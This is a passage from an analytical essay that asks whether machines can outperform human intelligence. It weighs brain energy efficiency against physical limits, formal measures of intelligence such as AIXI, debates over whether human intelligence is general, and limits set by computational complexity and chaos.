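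A copy of an AI system includes everything it has learned as well as its code. A surgeon trains for a decade or more, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. If a program learned to plan operations, a hospital could make an equally good copy in the time it takes to transfer a file. Even a large training cost would be spread over all the copies. Operators can also set many copies to work on one problem and keep the best answer, which helps most when answers are easy to check. But identical copies miss the same things, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand experts with different training.

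Operators can stop a program, store its exact state and restart it years later, or go back to an earlier state if something goes wrong. They pay for computing only when they have work to do, while a firm has to keep paying its salaried accountants between tax seasons.

Sharing knowledge may matter even more. People do it through speech and writing, which are slow and lose a good deal of it. Present AI systems learn by making small adjustments to millions or billions of internal numbers. Identical copies working on different cases can average their adjustments, so each learns from the experience of all. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide, for instance if it leaves out the reasons.

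Genewein and colleagues also mention disadvantages of digital machines. Analog machines, which compute with continuous quantities such as voltages, might use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people think in useful abstractions because they can take in and communicate so little at a time. A machine without that limit might never need to develop such abstractions. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some of people's abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

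### The Landauer limit and the cost of a brain's work

To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible pasts lead to the same present. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow possibilities to vanish in this way without compensation, and the surroundings have to become more disordered by taking up heat. This is the reason for the Landauer limit, which is

E = kT ln 2,

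where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that spent its whole 20 watts on erasing bits at this price could erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

How close the brain comes to this ceiling depends on how much computing it does, which nobody has measured. The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought it less than 10 per cent likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

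His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the calculation he trusts most. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Estimates from other methods vary more widely. For example, scaling up from neural-network models of the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

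Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need fewer. His figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly, which are often the bottlenecks in practice.

For comparison, Nvidia rates its B200, a chip in wide use in 2026, at a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. It uses about 1,000 watts, so it performs roughly 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt. The table uses this rate to convert Carlsmith's range into watts. The power figures assume the chips run at their rated speed, and they exclude cooling and other equipment.

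| FLOP per second needed | Power at the B200's rate | Electricity per hour at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour | Bit erasures a 20-watt brain could afford per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 watts | 0.05 cents | 700 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 500 watts | 5 cents | 7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 kilowatts | $5 | 70,000 |
| 10²¹ | 500 megawatts | $50,000 | 7 |

On Carlsmith's central figure, the brain does about 25 times as much computation per watt as the chip, but it is still far from the Landauer limit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and then discarding them requires about 32 erasures. At the limit, the energy the brain uses per operation would be enough for 7 million, so physics would allow the same work with roughly a 200,000th of the energy. On his highest figure, the energy per operation would be enough for only 7 erasures, fewer than one such multiplication requires. Carlsmith uses this kind of reasoning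 to argue that the computation needed to match the brain is unlikely to be much higher than that figure.

The brain could remain more energy-efficient than machines forever and still do slower and worse work than they do. A machine can draw as much power as its owner will pay for, while a person cannot eat more and think with 2,000 watts. Efficiency does affect whether machines are cheaper than people. At 50 kilowatts, the electricity costs less than an expert's wage, though the chips cost extra, but at 500 megawatts it would be cheaper to hire the expert.

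### The claim that the brain is already at 79 per cent

Ma and Guo disagree that the brain is so far from physical limits. They calculate that its computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, an efficiency of 79 per cent. They estimate the efficiency of the most advanced chips at about 10⁻⁷ per cent.

The calculation rests on a model of how the brain stores information. Ma and Guo simulated groups of 5 to 15,600 neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere. In their exhaustive test of a five-neuron group, 94 per cent of the starting patterns settled into a repeating electrical waveform. They treat each distinct waveform as stored information, which they count as erased when new input replaces it with a new waveform. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons, the model gives a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts.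 They compare that limit with 3 watts, an estimate of what the brain spends on computing and communication, rather than with the brain's full 20 watts, which would give an efficiency of 12 per cent.

At body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second. That is 128 bits for each FLOP, the size of two 64-bit numbers, so the calculation apparently assumes that the brain erases both inputs of a high-precision sum each time. The efficiency then depends almost entirely on how many FLOP the brain performs a second. Ma and Guo's other method gives 1.72 × 10¹⁸, which would lower the efficiency to 22 per cent. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ would lower it to about 0.01 per cent. Ma and Guo call their limit "merely a rough reference", but they also say that the high efficiency supports their model. This is circular, because they used the model to calculate the efficiency.

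Even if the 79 per cent estimate is right, it would show only that no device at body temperature could perform the same erasures for much less energy. A device might still do the same tasks for less by performing fewer erasures. For example, someone can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by doing 99 additions, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both methods could run at 100 per cent of the Landauer limit, but the second would use far less energy because it needs fewer steps. The estimate also would not limit what a machine could do with more than 3 watts.

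### Cannell's argument and his critics

Cannell reaches a similar conclusion by estimating the least energy the brain's parts could use. He models a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using some energy to pass a bit on. If each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, the brain's wiring would need between 0.1 and 1 watt. He treats each synapse as a small analog multiplier that needs about 100,000 charged particles to overcome noise, which adds a similar amount. Since he puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for its size.

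This would also explain why brains are slow. Energy use rises in proportion to switching rate, so a brain running at a million cycles a second would draw 10 kilowatts. At a billion cycles a second, it would draw 10 megawatts and its surface would be hotter than the sun's. Cannell argues that, with a fixed amount of energy, a learning machine does better with a large, slow memory than with a small, fast one. He calculates that moving data alone would use 300 kilowatts in a chip that read 10¹⁵ bits across 3 centimetres a hundred times a second.

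*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) objects that most of these energy requirements come from engineering rather than thermodynamics. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, but moving one does not. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A reliable memory needs more energy to hold each bit, but a designer can in principle recover all of it except kT ln 2. A machine also doesn't have to multiply in analog form. Cannell's figure for an 8-bit multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts, while the Landauer limit for doing it digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts.

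Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. But one of the objections applied to conventional hardware too. In a prize contest on his claims, a commenter called spxtr calculated the energy loss in an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal goes in, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had given 10 as a theoretical minimum. The organiser, who had previously given a talk on Cannell's view, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that he had become "much more skeptical", and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid. He still found the points about design trade-offs sensible.

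Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report had different views of how efficient the brain is. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, noting that cells sometimes use chemical gradients involving billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Wolpert presumed that the brain must be highly optimised because it uses so much energy. He also doubted that reversible computing, which avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing information, would save energy in practice. Both could be right if evolution has found nearly the best brain that cells can make but cells are a poor material for computing.

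Cannell claims that the brain is about as good as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts, a radius of 10 centimetres and about ten billion moments of experience. Even if he is right, this does not count against machines outperforming people, because a data centre is not bound by any of these limits. He expected that brain-sized AI systems could each run on a kilowatt or less, and that people could power billions of them without dramatically increasing the world's electricity supply. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could rewrite itself on the same hardware and become vastly more capable within days.

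### Whether superintelligence would need too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they think energy rules it out on today's kind of chip. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Their calculation then goes as follows.

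1. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same slow pace would take 2.7 gigawatts.
2. Running the simulation in real time multiplies this by 30,000, to 8.1 × 10¹³ watts.
3. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. If a superintelligence has to exceed us by the same margin, it needs three times as much, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts.
4. If it has to exceed all 8 billion people together, it needs 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts.

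Their published figures are 9.7 × 10¹⁴ and 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts. Both are about four times too high, because they divide 2.7 gigawatts by their figure of 12 watts for the brain and get 9 × 10⁸ instead of about 2.2 × 10⁸. The error makes little difference, since even the corrected figure for outdoing a single brain is 200 times the roughly 1.2 × 10¹² watts that the United States could generate in 2022.

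The first step is the weak point because it assumes that a machine has to simulate the brain's biology to match its performance. Stiefel and Coggan reply that a machine of any design would have to do the same amount of computation, but they concede that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. That would lower the corrected figure for a single brain to about a fifth of US generating capacity, which would be extremely expensive but no longer impossible.

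There is also reason to think the simulation does far more computation than the brain. Scaled up to a human brain, it would use about 4 × 10²³ FLOP for each simulated second. If the brain itself did that many operations and erased just one bit in each, it would have to give off about 1,200 watts, far more than it does. Most of the simulation's arithmetic must therefore go into reproducing chemistry that happens by itself in living tissue. Similarly, adding two numbers doesn't require simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom, which would take a supercomputer.

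The rest of their method is useful with other inputs. Carlsmith's central estimate works out to 500 watts per brain on a B200, and we can apply it to a group of 30,000 experts instead of the whole of humanity. If we keep the factor of three and add a factor of ten for finishing in a tenth of the time, as in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, the group needs 450 megawatts. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for each brain, it needs 45 gigawatts, about 4 per cent of US capacity. At 10²¹, it needs several hundred times US capacity, and Stiefel and Coggan would be right about present hardware. The objection therefore holds only if the true figure is near or beyond the top of Carlsmith's range.

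AI systems' achievements by 2026 suggest that the power needed is lower than Stiefel and Coggan's estimate, at least for some kinds of work. Among other examples, Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs. They also say that companies are now building gigawatt-scale infrastructure for AI. Even if one of these jobs had used a whole gigawatt site, which is probably a large overestimate, it would have used only about an 80,000th of the power that Stiefel and Coggan's second step assigns to a single human mind.

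They could answer that these domains are limited, and they said in advance that success in limited domains would not count. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the energy estimate. It noted that the largest supercomputer uses over a million times as much power as a brain and does not approximate human intelligence, and that people can often learn something from one example, while AI systems typically cannot. No system yet meets the standard of outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything, so nobody knows how much power that would take. The abilities machines still lack might need much more computation than the ones they already have.

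But Chiel and colleagues want engineers to copy the ways brains save energy. In the parts of the brain that handle learning and decisions, most neurons are silent most of the time, and each connects to only a small fraction of the others, whereas a typical AI chip multiplies every input by every weight. Intel's experimental Loihi 2 chip already computes with spikes to save power. To the extent that such designs work, engineers can reduce the brain's lead in efficiency.

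## Whether human intelligence is already fully general

Better hardware matters only if it's possible to think better than people do. Some critics doubt this, arguing either that people can already understand anything that can be understood, or that "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. Mathematicians have tried to define the phrase precisely.

### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has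 to learn from the rewards what works.

Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
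- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10 because it follows from a simpler rule.

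Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the same one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to switch buttons each time to earn a reward. The third is chess. The rewards and program lengths in this table are invented, and a real description of chess would need far more than 10 bits.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward | Reward of a learner that remembers its last move |
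|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switch buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The simple learner's score is 0.9/4 + 0.5/8, or about 0.29. The chess program plays perfectly but scores almost nothing because it can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would also score very low, and they think a measure of general intelligence should give that result.

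They do not know how well a person would score on the universal intelligence measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) suggests that a single agent combining the AI systems of 2020 would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems. Nobody has measured this, and an exact measurement is impossible because Kolmogorov complexity (K) is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a practical test can at best approximate it.

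### AIXI, the highest possible score

AIXI, the formal version of the Universal AI mentioned earlier, is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter defined it some years before the measure. It chooses each action as follows.

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and less to the others.
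3. It works out the expected reward of every possible plan, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, and then repeats the process.

AIXI experiments only when it expects the information to increase its later reward. It gets the highest average reward across environments, but other agents can do better in particular ones. For example, an agent that always presses the left button will do better where that button always gives the reward, since AIXI may need to try both buttons.

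No computer can run AIXI. Finding K requires checking whether any shorter program gives the same description. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them (the halting problem). Even if K were known, there would be too many possible futures to work through. Genewein and colleagues report that programs approximating AIXI improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

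Computable agents can still come as close to AIXI's score as we like, at least if later rewards count for less. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, using an agent that looks up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. As with the tables of answers discussed earlier, we might never find out which moves to put in the table.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

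The score also depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes K by no more than the length of that program. But even a few bits can change the weights a lot. If the designer of a new reference machine built the rules of chess into it, chess might take 1 bit, and the two button games 11 and 12 bits. No program length in the table would change by more than 9 bits, but the chess program would now score 0.5 and both learners would score less than 0.001.

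Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter later proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score under some reference machine. A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. They describe a version that starts out nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields some reward, this AIXI never departs from it, so it never gets evidence that its belief is wrong.

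Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to decide which ones are natural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

The claim that machines will outperform people does not need these weights, because a machine that did at least as well as people in every environment would score at least as high under any weights. But no machine that ever behaves differently from people can do this across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can match another everywhere and beat it somewhere, because some environment always rewards exactly what the other agent does and punishes everything else. An environment could, for example, reward the arithmetic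 mistakes people make. The comparison therefore makes sense only for tasks that somebody has a reason to care about, which is how most people would understand it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems came up earlier, argues that people are already "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any being could understand.

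1. Universal computers differ in speed and memory, but not in which functions they can compute.
2. A person with enough time and paper can follow any exact instructions, so people are universal in this sense too.
3. People can also create new explanations by making guesses and criticising them. They have done so for things that were of no use to their ancestors, such as the interior of stars, and there is no known subject where the process has to stop.
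4. If an explanation is too long to hold in mind, people can write it down or use computers to help.
5. So a machine might think faster and remember more, but it could not understand anything that people never could.

On this view, the gap between people and machines would be unlike the gap between chimpanzees and people, because a chimpanzee will not learn number theory no matter how much time it has.

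The third step is hard to establish, because following instructions is different from inventing them, and nobody has shown that people can reach every explanation by guessing and criticising. Even if Deutsch is right, an ability that exists in principle can be of little practical use. A person doing one arithmetic step a second would need about 32 million years to do what a computer running at 10¹⁵ steps a second does in one second.

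Mistakes limit people too. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a chain of 10,000 steps will be entirely correct only about once in 22,000 attempts. If the chance is one in a million, the chain will be correct 99 times in 100. People can check their work, but that takes time, and someone who can hold only a few ideas in mind has to keep going back to her notes. Yampolskiy suggests that a task is beyond people if they couldn't learn it in a 120-year lifespan but a computer could learn it in seconds. A research group can outlive its members, but this helps only if they can divide the problem or pass on what they know.

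Yampolskiy gives examples of things that AI can do and unaided people cannot, such as estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice, or telling whether they smoke from a picture of their retina. Deutsch could reply that these programs find patterns rather than explanations. That may be true, but a reliable pattern may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a patient smokes.

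Deutsch's position is also compatible with machines outperforming people, since they could do the same work much faster. And if people keep up only by giving the hard thinking to a computer, the computer is doing the task.

### Whether there is a scale to climb

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is worse than us at most other things. Kelly expects engineers to produce many strange new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways, but he does not expect any one of them to be better at everything. His reason is that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does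 everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but machines can outperform people without one, because we can compare results for each task separately. Kelly compares minds to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything. If thinking machines reach the same position, they will outperform people at every cognitive task, even if no single machine does. Trade-offs also apply mainly between designs with similar resources, so a general-purpose machine with a thousand times the memory of a specialist could beat the specialist at its own task.

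Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, since no physical quantity known to science is infinite. But a limit could lie anywhere, and Walsh sees no reason to think we are at it.

In a discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, Steven Pinker accepts that psychologists measure something real when they measure g, the general factor behind people's tendency to do well or badly across many mental tests. But he says g describes only differences among people, within the human range. He compares it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a super-athlete. He also argues that if superintelligence meant very high test scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits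 far better than any person. He likens the idea of superintelligence to that of superpowers. We can imagine Superman and would recognise him, but no single physiology could give him all his powers.

Aaronson replies in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that if we could recognise superintelligence, the concept is coherent, and the only question is whether physics allows it. He means a being whose insight exceeds that of the mathematician John von Neumann as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He mentions the limits on brain size described earlier and adds that evolution did not select brains for algebraic number theory, so he sees no reason to think our brains are near the physical limit.

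He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably ask why one machine should do such different things. One principle, universal computation, turned out to be enough for all of them. Pinker's counterexample, like the domed cities mentioned earlier, is the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which would be very difficult to build and of little use. Together, the examples show only that some predictions come true and others don't. But Pinker's objection to extrapolating g seems correct, and people who expect machines to outperform humans don't need to rely on g.

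François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. In *Quickies*, Aaronson discusses an essay in which Chollet tries to show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. By Aaronson's account, Chollet argues that most intelligence is in culture rather than individuals, that people with extremely high intelligence do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that machines will not improve themselves recursively because people don't. Aaronson finds some of the criticisms valuable but says the essay comes nowhere near the standard of proof that computer scientists require for impossibility. He offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples to the claim about achievement.

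The point about culture seems the most important of these. A lone genius without books or colleagues would achieve little, and the same might be true of a machine. But a machine can read the books, and copies of it can work together. In later work from 2019, quoted by Yampolskiy, Chollet writes that there is no prior reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper limit, and that people may build systems with greater powers of generalisation. He also gives examples of how specialised we are. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest available rules at finding the longest route.

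### No free lunch

Some sceptics, including Chollet in the essay that Aaronson criticised, rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems concern programs that search for the best answer to a problem by trying one candidate after another. If these programs never try the same candidate twice, they all perform equally well on average over every possible problem, with each problem counting equally.

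Suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Opening one box doesn't help you predict what is in the others, so you will find half a coin per box on average, whatever order you open them in. A clever search can therefore do no better than a random one. But if coins usually came in neighbouring boxes, you would find them sooner by looking next to each coin you found.

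The real world is much more like the second case. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, and nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours. If all possible continuations of 2, 4, 6, 8 were equally likely, 58 would be as likely to come next as 10, and we could learn nothing from experience. Chollet himself notes that the theorems assume a uniform spread of problems, which does not describe the tasks that matter in our universe. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues that partly attributes the success of neural networks to regularities in physics, such as symmetry and the tendency of things to affect mainly their neighbours.

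The theorems also apply to people. If they meant that no machine could be better than us in practice, they would also mean that we are no better than random guessing. Yampolskiy says that an AI can avoid the theorems by choosing among many algorithms, but this seems mistaken, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. People and machines can both do better than random guessing because the problems they face have structure. The theorems show that a good problem-solver needs assumptions that suit its problems, and there is no reason why ours should suit every problem best.

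### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly disagreed about this question in December 2025. LeCun had long said that people think they are general only because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to understand. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are general in Turing's sense because they could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data.

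LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is general even in Turing's sense, and argue that such generality would not matter because people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess by human standards, but an ordinary computer easily beats him, and they conclude that people are bad at chess.

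A simple calculation supports the view that human intelligence is not fully general. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs contains 2⁵⁰ answers, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits. If Cannell is right that a brain stores about 10¹⁵ bits, it could not hold a typical rule of this size. But a supercomputer with 400 terabytes of memory could not hold a typical rule with 52 inputs, so by this standard machines are hardly more general than we are. Most of these rules also have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn them.

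LeCun gave a more concrete example in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. In this thought experiment, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is organised for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image. No one has tried this, but it shows how a brain could be general in Turing's sense and still depend heavily on built-in assumptions.

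Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Hassabis means what a brain could learn without limits on time or memory, while LeCun means what people manage with the limits they have. Both could be right, and machines could still outperform people either way. A home computer from 1980 and a modern supercomputer are both general in Turing's sense, if we ignore memory limits, but the supercomputer is better at practically every calculation.

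If LeCun is right, machines have even more room to surpass us. Goldfeder and colleagues think that researchers should stop aiming for generality and build specialists, since an AI that predicts protein structures doesn't also need to do laundry. They define their goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", as a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. LeCun doubts that today's language models will meet this definition, but a machine that did would outperform people at all cognitive tasks once it had learned them.

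## Tasks on which no machine could do much better than people

Even if minds better than ours are possible, they could not improve the quality of work that people already do perfectly. They might gain little on problems that are too hard for anyone, or on tasks whose results depend largely on chance. More hardware or better software would not remove these limits. How much the limits matter for dominance depends on how many tasks have a limit close to human performance.

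### Tasks that people already do perfectly

People can do some tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses or taking a restaurant booking. A booking with the right name, time and number of guests cannot be improved.

People do make mistakes at easy tasks, however, and how much better a machine could do depends on whether we compare success rates or numbers of mistakes. Over 10,000 hotel bookings, a clerk who gets 99% right makes 100 mistakes, while a machine that gets 99.99% right makes one. The machine's success rate is only about one percentage point higher, but it makes a hundredth as many mistakes. In work with thousands of steps that all have to be right, such as the long chains of reasoning described earlier, that difference could decide whether the result is any use.

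### Problems that are too hard for anyone

Finding the best answer to some problems takes a great deal of computation. Suppose a firm has to decide which of n projects to fund, and the value of each project depends on which others go ahead. There are 2ⁿ combinations. If the firm can do no better than check them all, each extra project doubles the work, and a thousand times more computing adds only about 10 projects, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A person who checked one combination a second for a day could handle 16 projects. A computer that checked 10¹⁵ a second could handle 66 in the same time, only about four times as many.

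Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the number of steps any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

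Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. They do not treat it as refuted, and specialists need to check a claimed proof of this kind, so it is safest to regard the hypothesis as open. A refutation would matter in practice only if it led to a usable method. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis. Someone who could solve problems of size 400 with it could reach size 900 with a thousand times more computing, instead of about 410. But the number of steps would still eventually outgrow any fixed power of n, so very large problems would remain impractical to solve.

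Much of today's encryption also depends on problems that people assume are hard but have not proved to be. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that American security agencies had issued a statement about recent advances in cryptography, and that large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. He considered the details unclear, so this is only a hint that some limits on what machines can do may be higher than people assume.

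The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a successor only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to Naam and to the broader claim that complexity would keep machines from doing much better than people.

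His main point is that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people with practical problems rarely need an exact answer or a method that works in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Its worst cases are intractable, yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and, for a map of 1,904,711 cities, a route at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Users can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it.

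Branwen adds that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors such as hardware speed, which can let one agent solve much larger problems than another. He quotes Scott Aaronson's point that complexity limits apply to brains as well as computers. To outdo us, machines would only need rules of thumb that are better than ours, even if imperfect. Small advantages can also compound. A trader who made 1 per cent more each week than a rival would be 68 per cent ahead after a year.

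These replies seem to defeat the claim that complexity keeps machines from doing better than people. But when people already have good approximate solutions, machines can have little room to improve on them. If a delivery company's routes are already within 5 per cent of the shortest length, no machine can shorten them by more than about 5 per cent. The machine's advantage in quality is largest on problems where people's usual methods miss good answers.

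### Chaos and chance

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a tiny difference today leads to a large one later. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 8 degrees. If τ is the doubling time, ε the error in today's measurement and Δ the largest error we can accept, the forecast stays useful for

t = τ × log₂(Δ/ε).

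If we measure today's temperature to within a quarter of a degree, the error can double five times before it reaches 8 degrees, which takes 10 days. To forecast 20 days ahead, we would have to measure the temperature 32 times more precisely, to about 0.008 degrees. For 30 days, the measurement would have to be about 1,000 times more precise than the original one. A more intelligent forecaster might build better instruments or correct faults in the model, but each extra day would still require about 1.4 times the precision.

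Such a system can sometimes be controlled even when it can't be predicted. Branwen quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A pilot doesn't need to predict every gust an hour ahead, because she can correct the plane's course as she goes. Limits on forecasting therefore restrict planning more than the ability to get results.

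Where chance remains, even the best forecaster will make errors. Researchers often measure forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

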